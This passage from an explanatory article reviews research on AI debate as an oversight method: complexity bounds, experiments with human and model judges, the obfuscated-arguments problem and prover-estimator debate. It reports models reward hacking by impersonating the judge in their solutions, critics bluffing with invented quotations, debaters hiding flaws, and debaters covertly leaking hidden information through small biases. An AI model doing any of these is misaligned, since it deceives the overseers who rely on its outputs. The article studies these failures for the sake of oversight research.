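Their main theorem shows that the number of bits the judge reads grows only in proportion to log n for exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomially long hint that depends only on the length of the input. The 2018 proposal had already shown that debate can settle PSPACE problems, but its judge might have to read the whole debate and then do a long calculation. Here, Alice writes out the judge's calculation too, and Bob points to one gate in it. Conversely, a judge who reads so few bits can follow only polynomially many paths, so the judging rule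 fits into a table that can serve as the hint.

The size bound also implies that if a debate about a function in NP needs log₂ n + 6 bits, the function's circuits need at least 8n gates. After decades of work, the best lower bound anyone has proved for such a function is about 5n gates. Proving that a debate about some NP problem needs even six bits more than the minimum would therefore be a breakthrough in complexity theory.

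This model gives the debaters unlimited computing power. They hardly need it for the circuit bound, where Alice only evaluates the circuit and Bob only checks it, but in the PSPACE/poly theorem the honest debater may have to search an exponentially large tree of replies. The model also has no oracle for human judgement. Deciding whether a study is flawed takes much more work than reading a bit, so reading 23 bits is not equivalent to getting 23 human opinions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters and human value judgements as open problems.

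### One prover instead of two

Debate needs two AI systems of similar ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that this is realistic and try to use a single prover instead. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved that a single prover isn't enough for some computations that consult an oracle. If the result depends on a million answers all being right, and there is no opponent to point out a false one, the judge has to check them all.

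Chen and colleagues therefore assume more about the computation or about the oracle. One option is to assume robustness, meaning that the output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. In their most efficient protocol for this case, the prover commits to a list of all the questions and answers, using a cryptographic fingerprint that stops it from changing them later. It then proves that the computation gives the claimed result with those answers. The judge picks about 1/ε entries at random and checks them with the oracle. When ε is one per cent, this takes on the order of 100 checks. The protocol is secure only against cheaters limited to polynomial time. Another version is secure against any cheater but needs more queries.

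The other option is to assume the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a function with so much mathematical structure that one query at a random point exposes most lies. A database can be put in this form, but there is little reason to think human judgement can.

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural when the oracle stands for people, who make mistakes anyway, and that asking several people the same question can provide it. That is plausible for a literature review with hundreds of studies, but it fits a legal contract poorly, because one misplaced comma can matter. Asking five people about each clause doesn't solve this, since a dishonest prover can confine its false answers to a single clause. With fixed human answers, cross-examination catches a lone error with one question, provided B is able and willing to find it.

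### Do debates help real judges?

The experiments so far test something more basic than these protocols. Judges in the experiments read the whole exchange and pick a winner, so the results show whether reading both sides makes a judge more accurate, but not how much human effort a one-step check would save.

Brown-Cohen co-authored an early large test of debate, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). The study used 128 questions from each of nine sets of two-choice questions, and made about five million model calls in total. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, and with judges that answered on their own.

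Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time. When the debaters could quote an article that the judge couldn't see, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than answering alone, though judges did better still if they read the article themselves. On text questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Extra rounds of argument didn't help.

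Kenton and colleagues also read 12 logic-task debates in which their strongest judge chose wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. The theory assumes a judge can reliably check one step once an opponent points to it, but in these debates the judge often couldn't.

People may be better debate judges than weaker AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 participants on little-known scientific and technological developments. They had about half of the participants start with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy produced no gain (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 after).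 The debate result is statistically significant, but participants started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing and ended only modestly above it. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised group accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

Results for AI judges varied by model. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models already knew most of the facts and so had little to gain. Their questions tested specialist knowledge rather than long chains of reasoning, so the study provides limited evidence about the tasks that debate theory addresses.

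Both of these studies only prompted models to debate, whereas the theory is about debaters trained to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026), which Brown-Cohen also co-authored, tests training directly. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and was rewarded if the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded more the less the judge believed the solution. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

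The baseline model soon learned to fool the judge, a failure called reward hacking. By the time training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7 per cent against 72.6 for the baseline. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and that result. The lasting accuracy matters more in practice than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

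This depended on limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer. Without a limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge, critics bluffed and invented quotations, but giving the first debater a rebuttal made the judge more reliable. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating several responses and keeping the best. They likewise found that longer debates were harder to win by fooling the judge.

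The judge in the training study also had a harder job than the judge in the theorems, because it had to decide whether the final answer was correct rather than whether the disputed step was. The answer could be right even if a critic exposed a real error in the reasoning, so the judge sometimes had to work out the problem for itself.

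## Can debate cope with arguments whose flaws nobody can find?

Unlike doubly-efficient debate, the older design called recursive debate doesn't require a debater to write out its whole argument. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims, Bob picks one that looks false, and they repeat this with the chosen subclaim until a person can judge what is left. The weakness is that Bob has to know which subclaim to pick.

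### How to hide a flaw

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater knows that an argument is flawed but can't find the flaw. The standard example uses a number that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test can show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains one. She and her opponent, Bob, can both run the test, so both know that at least one of the ten claims is false. But Bob would have to factor the number to find out which, and nobody knows a polynomial-time way to do that on an ordinary computer. If he guesses an interval, Alice splits it into ten more. Almost every path ends at a true statement, in which case Alice wins.

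Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge, because Bob could explain that factoring is hard, so his failure to find a mistake proves little. Their experiments, in which people debated physics problems about icebergs, train tracks and a ball on a string, worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied.

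They also gave a method from formal logic for defending a false claim F. A debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, the second is true, because in logic a false statement implies anything. A debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which assertion is wrong. The same method splits each assertion into two more, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, only one of them false.

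Honest long arguments can look the same as obfuscated ones, so distrusting all long arguments doesn't solve the problem. In both cases one debater says the argument is probably sound, and the other says it probably has a mistake somewhere. A spot check rarely tells them apart, because it always finds a true step in an honest argument and nearly always finds one in an obfuscated argument. In the physics debates, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about one small claim to side with the honest debater.

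### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded by no longer asking Bob to find the flaw. In their protocol Alice is the prover, and Bob is an estimator who only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The version of July 2026 works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A trusted random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no, and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
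2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims. An agreed rule, such as "all must be true" or "most must be true", settles the claim once the subclaims are settled.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A random draw from those probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and the rule turns the results into a 1 or a 0. If Alice said "too low", her reward is proportional to this result minus Bob's earlier probability. "Too high" reverses the sign, and "about right" earns nothing.
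5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
6. After d splits, people judge the last subclaim, using evidence from a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. Alice's reward follows the same formula, with their verdict in place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and each round counts for more than the one before by a fixed factor ρ. Step 4 tests whether Bob contradicts himself. Its average result equals the probability that his new estimates imply for the claim, so Alice can expect to gain only if the new estimates differ from the old one in the direction she predicted.

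Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold, and one has a flaw that neither side can locate. Bob, who has said that the claim is false, now says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 1/10 chance of being the false one. This agrees with his earlier answer, so Alice gains nothing from the consistency test. She then picks a subclaim and says that Bob's 9/10 probability of its being true is too low. If people then judge that subclaim, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, which averages zero. Under the older rules, Alice would have won nine debates out of ten with the same argument. If she splits again and hides the flaw again, Bob's typical error shrinks to about 1/100.

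The two guarantees are as follows. For completeness, Alice must know the right answer to the claim and to every subclaim in her argument, and the argument must be stable, a condition explained below. She can then earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful Bob is. For soundness, whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob of limited size who keeps her average reward below

P/ρ^(d+1) + η,

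where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as Bob gets more computing power.

To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct a Bob whose probabilities Alice can't tell from the truth on average. They start with a Bob who treats every combination of answers as equally likely. They look for a test, built from Alice's behaviour, that separates his estimates from the true answers, then adjust the estimates to reduce the difference, and repeat. This takes only a limited number of adjustments, so the final Bob is not too much larger than Alice. Nobody could run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It proves that a good Bob exists, but training would have to find him some other way.

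### Stability and its price

A dishonest Bob could try to defeat a true argument by doubting every part of it slightly. Stability limits how much he can achieve this way. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims can change the probability of the main claim by at most ρε.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Brown-Cohen co-wrote, gives an example in which a claim counts as true if most published studies support it. Suppose two-thirds do. To overturn the majority, at least a sixth of all the studies have to drop out of the supporting group. If each supporting study has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then on average at most ⅔ε of all studies drop out, so the chance of losing a sixth is at most ⅔ε ÷ ⅙ = 4ε. So ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If only 50 studies out of 99 support the claim, a single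 failure overturns it and ρ is 50. For an argument with ten steps that must all hold, ρ is 10.

With ρ = 4 and three splits, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/4⁴, or 1/256, though the final human judgement can be worth up to 1. Bob still can't gain by taking this away from her. Suppose the right answer is yes and Bob gives it a probability of zero, which saves him 1/256. To stay consistent, he has to be wrong by at least 1/4 on some subclaim at the first split, 1/16 at the second and 1/64 at the third, with Alice following his largest error each time. When people judge the last subclaim, he loses at least 1/64, four times what he saved. If he drops the lie earlier, he loses the same 1/64 on the consistency test, because the contradiction is larger but the stakes in that round are smaller.

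However, Alice earns only slightly more by playing honestly than dishonestly. An Alice who is right nine times out of ten might earn only 1/2,560 less than one who is always right, so η has to be smaller than that for the difference to show. Bob's work grows with 1/η², which at this precision is about 6.5 million. The bound on his size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), about a billion for ten subclaims, because he may have to keep track of every combination of answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat his work as comparable to Alice's because q stays fixed as the task grows. These are upper limits from a proof, and a trained Bob might need much less, but limits this large give little reassurance about a practical system.

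Soundness doesn't require stability. If the only arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects the claim because it can't distinguish those arguments from false ones. This makes the protocol less useful but doesn't help a dishonest Alice.

### The error in the first version

The first preprint, from June 2025, had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, found and fixed the error. The corrected definition limits changes in the overall chance that each subclaim is true (its marginal probability), instead of the chance that it is true given the answers to earlier subclaims (its conditional probability).

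The difference matters when Bob claims that errors occur together. Suppose a claim rests on the majority of nine sound studies, and Bob gives each study a 90 per cent chance of being right. If he treats them as independent, the majority is right with probability 99.9 per cent. If he instead says there is a 10 per cent chance that all nine are wrong at once, each study still has a 90 per cent chance of being right, but the majority's chance falls to 90 per cent as well. His conditional probabilities are then very wrong, since he holds that if the first study fails, the second is certain to fail too. The corrected definition limits Bob in this case, which the original did not do because it considered only small changes in conditional probabilities.

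It also changes what we can require of an argument. In their forum post of June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving wanted arguments in which 90 per cent confidence in each subclaim would justify, say, 95 per cent confidence in the main claim. No argument can guarantee this if Bob says that the subclaims fail together. The corrected definition allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each split, and the rising rewards compensate for this growth.

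### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, who had described the problem with Christiano in 2020, commented on the June 2025 post, which covered the uncorrected version. Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. In Barnes's view, the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. The problem in the 2020 post was how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones that look the same. A protocol can always avoid accepting obfuscated arguments by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated, but then it rejects many honest arguments too. Barnes also called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and expected it to be changed. The July 2026 revision has the same title, though its abstract uses the weaker word "mitigate".

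Irving replied, "I agree with this!" and hoped for more experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to provoke obfuscation. Irving thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on debate, pressed Barnes for reasons. Pfau argued that even if Barnes had known all along that obfuscation threatens only completeness, the result should still be significant news to most people who hadn't. Barnes answered that it had always been a completeness problem.

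Barnes seems to be right on this point, and the correction doesn't change that. Barnes also objected that the 2025 definition excluded every argument in which errors add up, such as a proof whose steps must all be correct. The new definition admits these arguments but reduces the honest reward, which falls to 1/10,000 with ten necessary subclaims at each of three splits. Many of the honest physics arguments were of this kind, though Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters might have found sturdier ones if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

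How often such arguments occur is an empirical question. Pfau proposed testing this with debates on questions such as whether a certain textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, where the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. They would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the ten-subclaim case, she could then pick a sound subclaim every time and collect 0.1 without risk. Irving answered that the theory assumes both debaters have the same abilities, as they would if one model played both roles. He added that any result of this kind needs a condition like "B knows what A knows". Letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or context would help meet that condition, but the guarantee fails if Alice is a stronger or very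 different model.

### A simpler protocol and a limit

In October 2026, Li and colleagues replaced the estimator with a protocol closer to the older debates. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive, which makes her lose at once, or picks a subclaim to pursue. He doesn't need to know where the flaw is. In the example with two-thirds of the studies, if Alice is lying about the majority, at least a quarter of the studies she cites must be false, so a random pick catches a lie at least one time in four.

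Bob's chance of ending at a false statement after d splits is at least 1/ρᵈ, which is 1/64 when ρ = 4 and d = 3. So about ρᵈ debates, times a factor that grows slowly with the size of the question, are enough to catch Alice almost certainly. With 99 studies at each of the three splits, a full search would cover nearly a million statements.

This protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, with stronger guarantees. The theorem for prover-estimator debate holds on average over many questions. Its equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best reply, which may depend on her strategy in complicated ways. In the new protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does.

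Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. If the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at each of d splits, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρᵈ queries. This limits how much better rules could help with the long, fragile arguments in Barnes's examples. To get past this limit, a protocol would have to use some knowledge of how human judgements are structured, and no theoretical work on debate has done that yet.

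### Honest debaters with other aims

A debater who always gives the right answer still has some choice about how to argue for it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can do so truthfully while choosing evidence that points to neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

Their proofs concern doubly-efficient debate, where Alice states a probability at every step. She can push each one slightly up or down to signal a hidden fact. For the least sensitive computations the protocol covers, a bias of up to 1/2,400 per step barely affects her chance of winning. The information she leaks grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the bias, so, ignoring constants, about six million steps would be enough to leak a yes-or-no secret. As a partial remedy,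 Holland and colleagues let Bob also object when Alice's errors lean in the same direction over many steps. Checking 10,000 steps together can expose biases about 100 times smaller than checking one step can, but it gives the judge more to check, and still smaller biases go undetected.

Nobody has shown how large such a leak could be in prover-estimator debate, but Alice has at least as much freedom there, since she writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list information hidden in subclaims as a problem for future work.

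### Would training reach the equilibrium?

The prover-estimator theorem implies that at equilibrium Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly, but it doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against something close to his best reply. Li and colleagues consider such leader-follower equilibria harder to train for than the kind in their own protocol.

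*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who don't know how the judge decides and have to learn it from verdicts. One small example has a single yes-or-no question and two possible arguments. One argument makes the judge give the right answer whatever the opponent replies, and the other lets the opponent decide the verdict. If the opponent tries only to minimise its worst-case losses, every strategy is equally good, because in the worst case it faces a correct argument every time and always loses. It may therefore settle on agreeing with everything. One time in four, the first debater starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, wins, and never has a reason to change.

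In this example, the problem can be fixed by measuring the opponent by its regret, which counts only the losses it could have avoided. This reduces expected mistakes from at least a quarter of all rounds to 1.5 in total. In another example, though, even debaters that minimise regret can be wrong half the time, while two debaters that cooperate to learn the answer make at most one mistake.

These are constructed cases with win-or-lose verdicts. Prover-estimator debate gives graded rewards, so the failures needn't carry over to it. Lechner and colleagues' result on unreliable judges is a more general concern. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels cause roughly k extra mistakes over a long run. They show that in debate, k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to k times d, where d is the number the debaters would have made with a perfect judge. Each wrong verdict can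 therefore do more damage when the judge's standards are harder to learn.
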